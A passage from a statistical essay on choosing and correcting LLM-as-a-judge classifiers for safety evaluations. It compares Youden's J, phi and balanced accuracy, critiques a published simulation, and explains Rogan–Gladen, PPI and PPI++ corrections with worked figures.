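| Measured difference | 1.23 points | 0.98 points |
| Standard error of the difference, n = 200 | 3.81 points | 3.00 points |
| φ at a 5% violation rate | 0.352 | 0.357 |
| Responses per model for 80% power | 15,100 | 14,600 |

Judge A's measured difference is 25% larger than Judge B's, but its standard error is 27% larger, so Judge A's higher J gives it no advantage. The same is true with more models. For the five models at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, with 200 responses each, either judge would put about 2.7 of the ten pairs in the wrong order on average, compared with 0.9 for true labels.

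These figures show that a lead of 0.12 in J can fail to reduce the required sample when violations are rare. They do not establish that Judge B is better, because the golden set has only 83 violations. Moving Judge A's TPR by one standard error in either direction changes its required sample to about 13,100 or 17,500, a much wider range than the difference between the judges.

The second pair of judges, Judges C and D, checks whether responses follow a required format.

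Judge C finds 50 of 200 violations and raises 20 false alarms on 800 harmless responses, for a TPR of 0.25, an FPR of 0.025 and a J of 0.225. Judge D finds 40 of the 200 but raises no false alarms, so its TPR and J are both 0.20. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge C, which has the higher balanced accuracy (0.61 against 0.60), although Judge D has the higher accuracy.

For models with violation rates near 20%, the share of violations in this golden set, φ is 0.35 for Judge C and 0.41 for Judge D. A tester therefore needs about a third more responses with Judge C than with Judge D. To tell 18% from 22% with 80% power, a tester would need about 12,600 responses per model with Judge C and 9,400 with Judge D, compared with 1,570 with true labels. Judge D raised no false alarms on 800 harmless responses. Its FPR may still be above zero, but by the rule of three it is probably below 0.375%. Even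 if it were 0.375%, a tester would need about 20% more responses with Judge C.

### When J and φ agree

If one judge has both a higher TPR and a lower FPR than another, it has a higher J, and a higher φ at every violation rate. J and φ can rank two judges differently only when one catches more violations and the other raises fewer false alarms, as in both pairs above.

In such cases the violation rate decides which judge needs fewer responses. The required sample is proportional to q(1 − q)/J², which expands to

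FPR(1 − FPR)/J² + p(1 − 2·FPR)/J − p².

The last term is the same for every judge, so the difference between two judges is linear in p, and which one needs fewer responses can change at most once as p rises. Judge B needs fewer responses than Judge A below a violation rate of about 7%. Above that rate Judge A needs fewer, which agrees with the ranking by J. For Judges C and D the change comes at about 62%, so ranking by J favors the less efficient judge at most rates a tester is likely to meet.

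False alarms matter so much for safe models because the first term does not shrink as p falls, while the corresponding quantity for true labels, p(1 − p), does. Telling a violation rate of 0.4% from one of 0.6% takes about 19,500 responses per model with true labels and about 1.3 million with Judge A.

Having people check every response that the judge flags removes the false alarms, and Lee, Kross and colleagues did this in their trial. It reduced the detectable difference from 7.6 points to 5.7. The checking took 34 hours of staff time, against an estimated 2,000 or more for reading the records in full. If people checked Judge A's flags without error, its TPR would stay at 0.76 and its FPR would fall to zero. Telling 4% from 6% would then take about 2,480 responses per model instead of 15,100, and people would check about 440 of the 2,480.

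The choice of a judge's threshold involves the same trade-off. Many classifiers give each response a score, and the tester decides how high the score must be to count as a violation. Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold with the highest J. Lee, Kross and colleagues report the error rates of their classifier on individual medical notes at three thresholds. A safety judge with those error rates would need the following samples to tell 4% from 6% with 80% power:

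| TPR | FPR | J | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 4,200 |
| 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 5,900 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 8,600 |

Of the three thresholds, the one with the highest J needs twice as many responses as the one with the lowest J. It would need the fewest only at violation rates above about 37%.

### Which violation rate to use for φ

Software usually computes φ directly from the golden set, and so at the golden set's own share of violations. For ranking, the relevant share is that of the models under test, and the two can differ widely, especially if someone has added violations to the golden set to measure the TPR more precisely. The result for Judges A and B depends on the choice:

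| Violation rate | φ, Judge A | φ, Judge B | Judged responses worth one true label (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.171 | 0.180 | 34, 31 |
| 5% | 0.352 | 0.357 | 8.1, 7.8 |
| 8.3% (the golden set) | 0.427 | 0.423 | 5.5, 5.6 |
| 20% | 0.555 | 0.519 | 3.3, 3.7 |
| 50% | 0.617 | 0.526 | 2.6, 3.6 |

A tester who calculated φ directly on the golden set would find Judge A slightly better, or much better if the set had been balanced. But Judge A would not suit models with violation rates of 1%. Collot and colleagues object to this weakness in metrics that depend on prevalence, but the tester can avoid it by taking only the TPR and FPR from the golden set and calculating φ at the models' violation rates.

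The tester can compare judges without knowing the true violation rates. J / sqrt(q(1 − q)) ranks judges in the same order as φ and uses the measured rate q, which the tester can observe by running each candidate judge on a pilot sample of the models' responses. The tester estimates J from the golden set, so a small difference between two judges may be due to chance.

A higher J also lets a judge tolerate larger differences in its error rates between models, an advantage that φ does not capture. Edge and colleagues warn that the 1/r² rule fails when measurement errors are related to the outcome under study, which for a judge means error rates that differ between models. If Judge A's FPR were more than about 1.3 points higher on Model X than on Model Y, its measured rates would put the two in the wrong order however many responses the tester collected. For Judge B, which has a lower J, a difference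 of about 1.0 point would be enough. Judge A is safer in this respect only if its error rates vary no more between models than Judge B's do, and neither J nor φ measures that variation.

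## Simulations: how the gap between the chosen judge and the best judge shrinks

The formulas above assume that the judges' error rates are known. A tester choosing among several judges must estimate those rates from a golden set, pick a judge by some metric, and then rank the models. A simulation can run all of these steps and count the model pairs ranked in the wrong order because the tester picked the wrong judge. Collot and colleagues ran such a simulation to support their case for balanced accuracy.

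### One simulated scenario

Each scenario has five steps:

1. The computer draws true violation rates for five models. Every rate from 1% to 50% is equally likely.
2. It draws a TPR and an FPR for each of three judges, independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
3. Each judge labels n responses from every model. For a model with true rate p, each response gets the label "violation" with probability FPR + J·p. The computer compares the measured rates with the true order and records each judge's ranking accuracy over the ten pairs of models. The judge with the highest ranking accuracy is the rank-optimal one.
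4. Each judge also labels a golden set, from which the computer calculates balanced accuracy, accuracy, F1 and macro-F1.
5. For each of these metrics, the computer selects the judge with the highest score. It notes whether this is the rank-optimal judge and, if not, how much ranking accuracy the choice cost.

The invented scenario below has a golden set with 10% violations. For simplicity, the metrics are the values that a very large golden set would give.

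| | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 9 of 10 |
| Judge 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 8 of 10 |
| Judge 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 2 of 10 |

Balanced accuracy selects Judge 1, which is rank-optimal, so its ranking gap is zero. The other three metrics select Judge 2 and have a gap of 0.1, or one pair in ten. Judge 3 is worse than chance, since it flags harmless responses more often than violations, and it gets most of the ranking backwards.

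### The published results

Over 100,000 scenarios, Collot and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Metric used to choose the judge | Chose the rank-optimal judge | Ranking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Picking one of the three judges at random would succeed about a third of the time. With so many scenarios, the standard error of each success rate is only about 0.15 percentage points, so chance does not explain the differences between the metrics. When five models are ranked, a ranking gap of 0.033 means one extra misordered pair in every three rankings, and a gap of 0.094 means nearly one in every ranking.

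### Changing the sample, the golden set and its mix

Collot and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. They kept the golden set at a fixed size and raised the number of evaluation samples from 25 to 51,000 per model. The ranking gap fell steadily for all four metrics, and balanced accuracy had the smallest gap at every sample size.

They instead held the evaluation samples fixed and varied the golden set over the same range, from 25 to 51,000 labels. For every metric, the gap shrank until the golden set reached about 1,000 to 2,000 labels, then hardly changed. With large golden sets, the gap for balanced accuracy was less than half the gap for accuracy.

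A small golden set is enough here because the simulated judges differ so much. Two judges drawn this way differ in J by 0.47 on average, and 100 violations and 100 harmless responses are enough to measure a judge's J to within a standard error of 0.07. Real candidates can be much closer. Judges C and D, which check response formats, have J values of 0.225 and 0.20. With their golden set of 1,000 responses, the standard error of that difference is about 0.04 if the two judges' errors are unrelated, which is too large to determine which judge has the higher J. Ranking such a pair would require a golden set of far more than 2,000 responses.

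The simulations also varied the share of violations in the golden set between balanced (30% to 70%), mildly rare (5% to 20%) and very rare (0.5% to 5%). As violations became rarer, the gap for balanced accuracy grew only slightly, while the gap for accuracy more than doubled and accuracy became the worst of the four metrics.

### How luck enters the ranking gap

In the invented scenario, Judge 1 ordered nine pairs correctly and Judge 2 ordered eight. With 200 responses per model, another run could easily reverse those counts. Judge 2 would then be rank-optimal, and choosing by balanced accuracy would leave a gap of 0.1, even though neither the judges nor the models had changed.

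Collot and colleagues call the judge with the highest ranking accuracy the "ground-truth best judge", but they identify it using the same finite draw of responses that produces the ranking. At small n, the judge they identify is often a mediocre one that was lucky. No metric calculated from a separate golden set can predict that luck, so every metric has a positive gap, even one that always picks the judge with the highest expected ranking accuracy.

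The **ranking gap** can therefore mean the distance to the judge that happened to do best in this draw, which Collot and colleagues report, or the distance to the judge with the highest expected ranking accuracy, the average over many repeated draws. The same distinction exists in bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payoffs. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) call the player's average shortfall against the machine that happened to pay most the expected regret, and the shortfall against the machine with the highest average payoff the pseudo-regret. The pseudo-regret is never larger than the expected regret. They prefer the pseudo-regret when payoffs are random, because it is more natural to compete against the best option in expectation.

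An example with two models shows how differently the two gaps behave. Suppose the models' true violation rates are 10% and 20%. The tester has chosen a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. The only other candidate is worse on both counts, with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3. The long-run measured rates are 26% and 32% with the chosen judge, and 33% and 36% with the other. The formula with Φ then gives the chance that each judge ranks the two models correctly.

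| n per model | Chosen judge right | Weaker judge right | Gap to whichever judge did best | Difference in expected ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68% | 59% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 83% | 67% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 91% | 74% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 98% | 84% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.02 |

With one pair, ranking accuracy is either 0 or 1, so the gap to whichever judge did best is 1 when the chosen judge is wrong and the weaker one is right, and 0 otherwise. At n = 25 this happens with probability 0.32 × 0.59, or 0.19. All of this gap is luck. Measured against the judge with the highest expected ranking accuracy, the tester's gap is zero at every sample size, because the tester already has that judge. (Counting ties as misses, as Collot and colleagues do, changes the figures in the last two columns by about 0.01 at most.)

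The last column shows how much the tester loses by choosing the weaker judge. The loss rises from 0.09 at 25 responses to 0.17 at 200, then falls to 0.02 at 2,000. The choice matters little with 25 responses, because both judges are close to guessing, or with 2,000, because both are nearly always right. It matters most in between, when the sample is large enough for the better judge to order the models reliably but too small for the weaker one to do so.

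The ranking gap in the simulation falls because luck matters less as n grows and because even poor judges eventually order the models correctly. The published gap can therefore fall steadily even if the real loss from choosing a worse judge rises at first. A tester who moves from 25 to 200 responses can't conclude from the smaller gap that the choice of judge matters less.

Chance also affects the simulation more than it would affect most real tests, because each simulated judge labels its own independent sample. Testers normally run all candidate judges on the same responses. An unusually bad batch from one model then affects every judge's ranking, so the rankings differ less by chance.

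The comparison between metrics is more robust than the gaps themselves. In each scenario, the gap is the ranking accuracy of the luckiest judge minus that of the chosen judge. The luckiest judge's accuracy is the same whichever metric is used to choose, so it cancels when one metric's average gap is subtracted from another's. If the tester in the example had chosen the weaker judge, the gap at n = 25 would have been 0.28 instead of 0.19, and the difference of 0.09 is the difference between the two judges' expected ranking accuracies. If the published gaps are averages over all scenarios, the same subtraction implies that choosing by balanced accuracy in the published simulation gave an average ranking accuracy 0.034 higher than choosing by accuracy and 0.061 higher than choosing by F1.

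### The gap with unlimited evaluation samples

As n grows without limit, luck disappears, and a judge's ranking accuracy approaches 1 if its J is positive and 0 if its J is negative. In the simulation, each judge is equally likely to have a positive or negative J, so all three have a negative J in one scenario out of eight. The gap in those scenarios is 0 whichever judge the tester chooses. In all other scenarios, the gap is 1 if the chosen judge has a negative J and 0 if it has a positive J. The average gap is therefore the probability that the metric picks a judge with a negative J, minus 1/8.

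When the judge is chosen by balanced accuracy, the gap approaches zero as the golden set grows. With a large golden set, the chosen judge is the one with the highest J, and that J is negative only if all three judges have a negative J.

When violations are very rare in the golden set, choosing the judge by accuracy leaves a gap that neither more evaluation samples nor more golden labels would reduce, as long as the labels had the same mix. Nearly all of the labels then concern harmless responses, so the most accurate judge is the one with the lowest FPR. The lowest of three random FPRs is 1/4 on average. The same judge's TPR can still be anything from 0 to 1, so there is a probability of 1/4 that it is below the FPR and J is negative. Subtracting the 1/8 of scenarios in which all judges are worse than chance leaves a gap of 1/8, or 0.125. Macro-F1 has the same limit, because the F1 for the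 harmless class also depends only on the FPR when violations are this rare, and the F1 for violations is close to zero for almost every judge.

F1 does the opposite. If the golden set has a share g of violations,

F1 = 2g·TPR / (g + g·TPR + (1 − g)·FPR),

which ranks judges in the same order as TPR / (FPR + g/(1 − g)). As g approaches zero, this becomes the ratio of TPR to FPR. The ratio is above 1 exactly when J is positive, so F1 never prefers a judge that is worse than chance to one that is better. As violations become more common in the golden set, F1 increasingly rewards judges that flag almost everything.

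Integrating over the simulation's draws gives the limits for mixes in between:

| Share of violations in the golden set | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.099 | 0.006 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.070 | 0.017 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.054 |

Accuracy equals balanced accuracy on a balanced golden set, so it has no gap there, while F1 does. Accuracy has a larger gap than F1 when fewer than about a third of the golden responses are violations.

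Success rates do not settle down in the same way. With unlimited samples, all judges with a positive J tie for the highest ranking accuracy, and the success rate depends on which of them counts as the rank-optimal judge. Collot and colleagues do not state a rule. If any tied judge counts, balanced accuracy succeeds every time. If only the first judge on the list counts, as in many software functions that return the position of a maximum, it succeeds much less often:

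| Judges with positive J | Probability | Chance that balanced accuracy picks the first tied judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 31/48, or about 65%, which is lower than the published 75.2%, even though every choice in this limit is as good as possible. A success rate could therefore fall as the sample grows and the rankings improve. The ranking gap does not have this problem because tied judges have the same ranking accuracy, so it does not matter which of them counts as the best.

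### Contradictions in the published account

Collot and colleagues describe the simulation in both the main text and an appendix, and the two descriptions differ in ways that affect what a reader can conclude from the results table.

The table comes from 200 evaluation samples per model and a golden set of 800 according to the main text, but from 2,000 of each according to the appendix. Because the ranking gap falls as n grows, a tester cannot use a gap of 0.033 to choose a sample size without knowing which sample sizes are correct. The paper also omits the share of violations in the table's golden set, which strongly affects accuracy and F1.

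According to the main text, choosing by accuracy or F1 leads to "roughly 30–50% more ranking error" than choosing by balanced accuracy. In the table, the error is about twice as large for accuracy (0.067 against 0.033) and nearly three times as large for F1 (0.094). The main text's lower figures may come from reversing the comparison. The appendix correctly calculates that switching from accuracy to balanced accuracy cuts the gap by 51%, which means that switching the other way roughly doubles it.

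There are also two definitions of the gap. The main text and the table's caption describe it as the average loss in scenarios where the metric missed the rank-optimal judge. The formula in the appendix averages over all scenarios, including those with no loss. The appendix's version fits the numbers more easily. With ten pairs, a miss costs at least 0.1 unless the two judges are tied, so an average of 0.033 per miss would require at least two thirds of the misses for balanced accuracy to be ties. That is possible with a large sample and a strict tie rule. If the caption is right after all, multiplying each gap by the metric's miss rate gives the average over all scenarios:

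| Metric | Published gap | Average over all scenarios, if the caption is right |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.049 | 0.014 |
| Accuracy | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| F1 | 0.094 | 0.036 |

The metrics rank in the same order under both definitions. Choosing by balanced accuracy instead of accuracy improves the result by 0.034 under one definition and 0.014 under the other, which is one extra correct pair in every three rankings or one in every seven.

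The caption to the figure on evaluation samples also disagrees with the table. In the caption, accuracy is the worst metric, with a success rate at least 10 points below balanced accuracy at moderate to large n, and F1 is only 2 to 5 points below. In the table, F1 is the worst, at 13.5 points below, and accuracy is 7.7 points below. One possible reason is that the two results come from golden sets with different shares of violations. With unlimited samples, F1 does worse than accuracy when violations are common in the golden set and better when they are rare.

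A smaller discrepancy is in the number of scenarios, which is 100,000 for the table but "typically" 10,000 to 20,000 in the appendix's description of the procedure. Even with 10,000 scenarios, the standard error of the success rates would be less than half a percentage point.

Despite these problems, balanced accuracy was the best of the four metrics for the simulated judges. It had the smallest gap in the table and in all three variations, and the limits derived above explain why. The gap still shrinks with more evaluation samples, and accuracy still performs poorly when violations are rare in the golden set. The size of balanced accuracy's advantage at any particular n remains uncertain. Someone with the simulation code could resolve most of the contradictions in minutes.

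### Simulated judges and real ones

Whether these results carry over to real judges depends on how the simulation draws its judges. It draws TPR and FPR uniformly from 0 to 1, so half of all judges are worse than chance. At least one of the three candidates is worse than chance in seven out of eight scenarios, and three quarters of scenarios include candidates both better and worse than chance. The simulation therefore largely tests whether a metric avoids judges that would reverse the ranking.

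A tester with a golden set would notice such a judge immediately and discard it or swap its labels. Without these judges, every limit in the table above would be zero, including the 1/8 for accuracy.

Good judges are scarce in the simulation, where only about 8% of judges have a J of at least 0.61, the value for Judge A. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two review comments made the same criticism had a TPR of 87.1% and an FPR of 3.2%. Its J is 0.84, which only about one simulated judge in 80 would reach. That task is not safety labelling, and some real judges are much weaker. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated the error rates of two judges on comparisons between three pairs of models. It found that their quality varied substantially and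 that both did poorly on one pair.

Independent draws also make the metrics agree more often than they might in practice. In half of all pairs of simulated judges, one judge has both the higher TPR and the lower FPR, so all four metrics prefer it. Among real candidates, the one with the higher TPR often has the higher FPR too, as when a tester adjusts the threshold of a single classifier, and the metrics can then disagree. On Collot and colleagues' datasets, the correlation between J and F1 was only 0.56. The simulation also did not include φ, the correlation between a judge's labels and the true ones, so it cannot show whether balanced accuracy would beat φ too.

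The simulated models are also easier to rank than most models that testers compare for safety. Five rates drawn between 1% and 50% average about 25%, and neighbouring rates are 8.2 percentage points apart on average. With Judge A, testers need about 120 responses per model for an 80% chance of correctly ordering two models with rates near 25% and that far apart. They need about 1,360 per model for the same chance with Models X and Y, whose rates are 4% and 6%. The sample size at which the published gap becomes negligible is therefore too small for well-trained models, probably by a factor of ten or more.

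Finally, each simulated judge has the same TPR and FPR on every model, an assumption that Collot and colleagues list among their limitations.

A more informative simulation would draw judges with positive J and a realistic trade-off between TPR and FPR, use violation rates of a few percent, run all judges on the same responses, and compare each judge with the best one in expectation. No published study appears to have done this or repeated the original simulation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the argument for J but addresses a different problem, the bias that arises when testers apply one set of estimated error rates to models on which the judge's actual error rates differ.

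### Other tests of how to choose a judge

The closest simulation is in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026). Its judges compared two texts and agreed with a human on the better one exactly 60% of the time. They differed only in which pairs they tended to get wrong. Some erred equally often on all pairs, and others mostly on pairs of very different quality. The rankings became much less accurate as more of the errors fell on these pairs, which should have been easy. A tester who chose among the judges by agreement would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

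They found a similar pattern with six real language models, each ranking 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays. They measured how often each judge kept its preference when the two texts swapped places. Over all pairs, this consistency correlated at 0.56 with the accuracy of the judge's ranking, which was not significant with only 12 data points. The correlation was 0.90 for the quarter of pairs furthest apart in quality and 0.25 for the closest quarter. Pointwise judges with constant error rates cannot differ in this way, because J alone determines how the measured difference grows with the true one.

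Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments, a task where people can reasonably disagree about the right label. The judge selected by common measures of agreement with human labels performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected by a measure that allowed for more than one acceptable answer. They assessed judges by their filtering decisions and prevalence estimates, so the 34% is not a ranking gap. The simulation leaves out the problem of disputed labels, since its golden set always has correct ones.

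The best real judges can differ little in how well they rank systems. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, used 48 judge set-ups to rank 63 AI systems by general response quality, with 500 prompts per system. They compared each ranking with one based on human votes, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The ten best judge models, each in its best set-up, scored from 0.78 to 0.83, which means they put roughly 89% to 92% of pairs in the human order. Choosing the tenth best judge instead of the best would therefore lower that share by only about 2.5 percentage points. They also found that judges with better scores on individual responses were not always better at ranking systems.

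Combining several judges does not necessarily help. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), which compared AI systems in pairs, a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge. When one judge disagreed with the human votes on a comparison, the others tended to disagree with them too. Errors by human judges can also change a ranking. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, studied search engines scored by human assessors, some of whom made large and systematic errors. The errors had little effect on the systems' average scores but a large effect on their order.

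## Correcting measured rates with trusted labels, and whether it changes the ranking

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can calculate the true violation rate from the measured one. Whether this can also correct the ranking depends on how the tester collects the trusted labels.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The measured rate is q = FPR + J·p, so solving for the violation rate gives

p = (measured rate − FPR) / J.

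Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for automated judges. Judge A has an FPR of 0.145 and a J of 0.614, so the correction changes Model X's measured rate from 17% to (0.170 − 0.145)/0.614, or 4.1%, and Model Y's from 18% to 5.7%. Both are close to the true rates of 4% and 6%.

The correction subtracts the same FPR from both rates and divides both by the same J. If the estimated J is positive, the model with the higher measured rate also has the higher corrected rate. This is true even if the estimates of TPR and FPR are wrong, as long as the tester uses the same ones for every model. The one exception is that two models with measured rates below 14.5% usually become tied, because the formula gives both a negative rate and testers usually replace negative rates with zero. With 200 responses, Model X's measured rate falls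 below 14.5% in roughly one run in five.

The correction increases the difference from the measured 1 point to 1.6 points, but its standard error grows by the same factor, so the difference is no more significant than before.

### What limits the precision of a corrected rate

A corrected rate inherits errors from the evaluation samples and from the golden set. With h harmless responses and v violations in the golden set, the variance (the squared standard error) that Lee and colleagues give is, restated for violations,

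[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/h + p²·TPR(1 − TPR)/v] / J².

More evaluation samples shrink only the first term, and more golden labels shrink only the second (for the FPR) and the third (for the TPR). For Model X and Judge A, whose golden set has 917 harmless responses and 83 violations, the formula gives the following:

| Evaluation samples | Golden labels | Standard error of the corrected rate |
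|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 200 | unlimited | 4.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| unlimited | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| unlimited | 4,000 | 0.9 points |

Up to about 1,100 evaluation samples, the first term is the larger source of error. Beyond that the golden set is.

Both models' corrected rates depend on the same golden set, so errors in it shift both rates in the same direction. At n = 10,000, the 95% intervals would be about 0.2% to 7.8% for Model X and 2.2% to 9.8% for Model Y. These intervals overlap heavily, but the measured rates would typically differ by 2.3 standard errors, which is statistically significant. A tester who judges by whether the corrected intervals overlap will therefore miss differences that the data support.

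In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and it labels 30% of the answers in an unlimited test set as correct. They report that about 200 golden labels, split equally between correct and incorrect answers, make the interval for the corrected rate narrower than 0.1. With these inputs, their formula gives a width of about 0.13 for 200 labels in total and just under 0.1 for 200 per class, so the published figure may be per class. The example is also favourable because the corrected rate is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval.

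An equal split is rarely the best one. In their rule, restated for violations, the number of harmless golden responses per violation should be about

(1/q − 1)·sqrt(FPR/(1 − TPR)).

The tester labels a small pilot set, for instance ten responses of each class, estimates the two error rates, and uses them to divide the remaining labels between the classes. For Judge A and a measured rate of 17%, the rule gives 3.8 harmless responses per violation. But the rule assumes that the judge is accurate enough for the measured rate to be close to the true one, and Judge A is not. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 20 harmless responses per violation. With 1,000 golden labels and unlimited evaluation samples, Model X's standard error would be 1.8 points at 20 to 1, 2.0 points under the rule and 2.5 points with an even split. An even split is still sensible for estimating J, and so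 for choosing a judge, but the estimate of a low violation rate depends mostly on the FPR.

People could label responses from the model under test instead of a golden set, and not use the judge at all. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge gives a more precise estimate, given the same number of human labels and unlimited judge labels. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 does so only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. By the same formula, at a violation rate of 5% the judge would need a TPR of about 0.96 and an FPR of about 0.04. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses, was accurate enough, whatever the true rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

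### Trusted labels from every model

A correction can change the ranking only if it adjusts different models by different amounts, which requires trusted labels from each model. Lee and colleagues report that where the raw judge distorted the ranking of models on Chatbot Arena, their correction brought it closer to the ranking based on human votes. Their correction must therefore have used separate estimates of the judge's error rates for different models.

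Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, skips the error rates and estimates the judge's bias on each model directly. For one model, it works as follows:

1. The judge labels a large number of the model's responses.
2. People label a smaller random sample of responses from the same model, and the judge labels these too.
3. On the smaller sample, the tester subtracts the trusted rate from the judge's rate. The result estimates how much the judge overstates this model's violation rate.
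4. The tester subtracts that amount from the judge's rate on the large sample.

When the judge is poor, the last step can add more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight λ:

estimate = trusted rate + λ·(judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the trusted labels. The λ that minimizes the variance is the covariance between the judge's labels and the trusted labels, divided by the product of the variance of the judge's labels and 1 + m/N, where m and N are the sizes of the small and large samples. The tester estimates this λ from the data. At least in large samples, the resulting variance is never higher than with trusted labels alone.

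In the invented results below, Model X writes in a style that sets off more false alarms.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate on 2,000 responses | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Judge's rate on 200 other responses | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Trusted rate on the same 200 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| PPI estimate | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| λ | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| PPI++ estimate | 4.1% | 5.9% |

The judge ranks Model X as less safe than Model Y. The Rogan–Gladen correction with Judge A's overall error rates keeps that order, giving 10.6% for Model X and 5.7% for Model Y. PPI and PPI++ both reverse it. Because λ is so low, the PPI++ estimates come almost entirely from the trusted labels. The λ values assume that the judge caught 6 of Model X's 8 violations and 9 of Model Y's 12.

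Correcting each model's rate separately can also make a correct ranking wrong. Suppose Judge A errs equally often on both models. With 2,000 judged responses per model, its measured rates rank the models correctly 85% of the time. Applying PPI++ with 100 trusted labels per model lowers this to 76%, because the small trusted samples add noise that outweighs the bias they remove.

### How many trusted labels a judge can save

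PPI++ reduces the number of trusted labels needed, but not by much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge can make each trusted label worth at most

1/(1 − φ²)

labels, where φ is again the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. The limit holds for every unbiased estimator that treats the judge as a black box, however many responses the judge labels, and PPI++ reaches it when that number is unlimited. At a 5% violation rate, Judge A's φ² is 0.124, so 100 trusted labels are worth at most 114. To tell Model X from Model Y with 80% power, a tester would need about 1,620 trusted labels per model with PPI++, compared with 1,860 without a judge.

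If the tester could assume equal error rates, 15,100 judged responses per model would be enough, with no trusted labels from either model.

Dorner and colleagues also show that the limit is a factor of two, with φ² at most 0.5, when the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's own score. They present this as a problem for evaluating frontier models, which may be better at a task than the judge. On a safety test, the score is the share of safe responses, so the second condition holds when the judge mislabels responses at least as often as the model violates the policy. Nearly any judge meets this condition when it labels a well-trained model's responses. Judge A, for example, mislabels about 15% of Model X's responses, while only 4% of them violate the policy. A judge would have to mislabel fewer than 4% of Model X's responses for the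 limit not to apply.

They computed the limit for real judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses. The limit stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels raised the savings, but not above two for the strongest models.

The same paper shows why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it ranks models. It used the judge's answers to MMLU questions as the answer key. GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly and Llama 3 70B answered 79%. With Llama's answers as the key, the order of the ten leading models changed considerably. A model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. If each question has only two possible answers and every model correctly answers every question the judge gets right, the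 ranking reverses completely, because better models disagree with the judge more often.

In the worst case, a judge that agrees with the true labels on a share r of responses can overstate one model's score by 1 − r and understate another's by the same amount. Without further assumptions, a judge with 85% agreement is therefore certain to rank two models correctly only if their scores are more than 30 points apart. A real judge's errors may distort the gap less than this, but the agreement rate alone can't show that they do.

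### Which estimator is the most precise

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the estimators when the trusted labels cover a random sample of the tested model's responses. In large samples, three estimators tie for the lowest variance: PPI++ with the best weight, maximum likelihood, and an estimator based on the efficient influence function. The third replaces each judge label with the fraction of actual positives among trusted responses with the same judge label, then corrects the average. PPI without the weight has the next-lowest variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the highest unless the judge is perfect.

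The simulations used 2,000 responses, of which 20, 100 or 200 had trusted labels. The judges' TPR, and the share of negatives they labelled correctly, ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. With the weakest judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++, because the method divides by a J of only 0.2. The paper's two real judges labelled 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons per pair of models, a tenth of which also had trusted labels:

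| Method | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| PPI++, maximum likelihood, influence function | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

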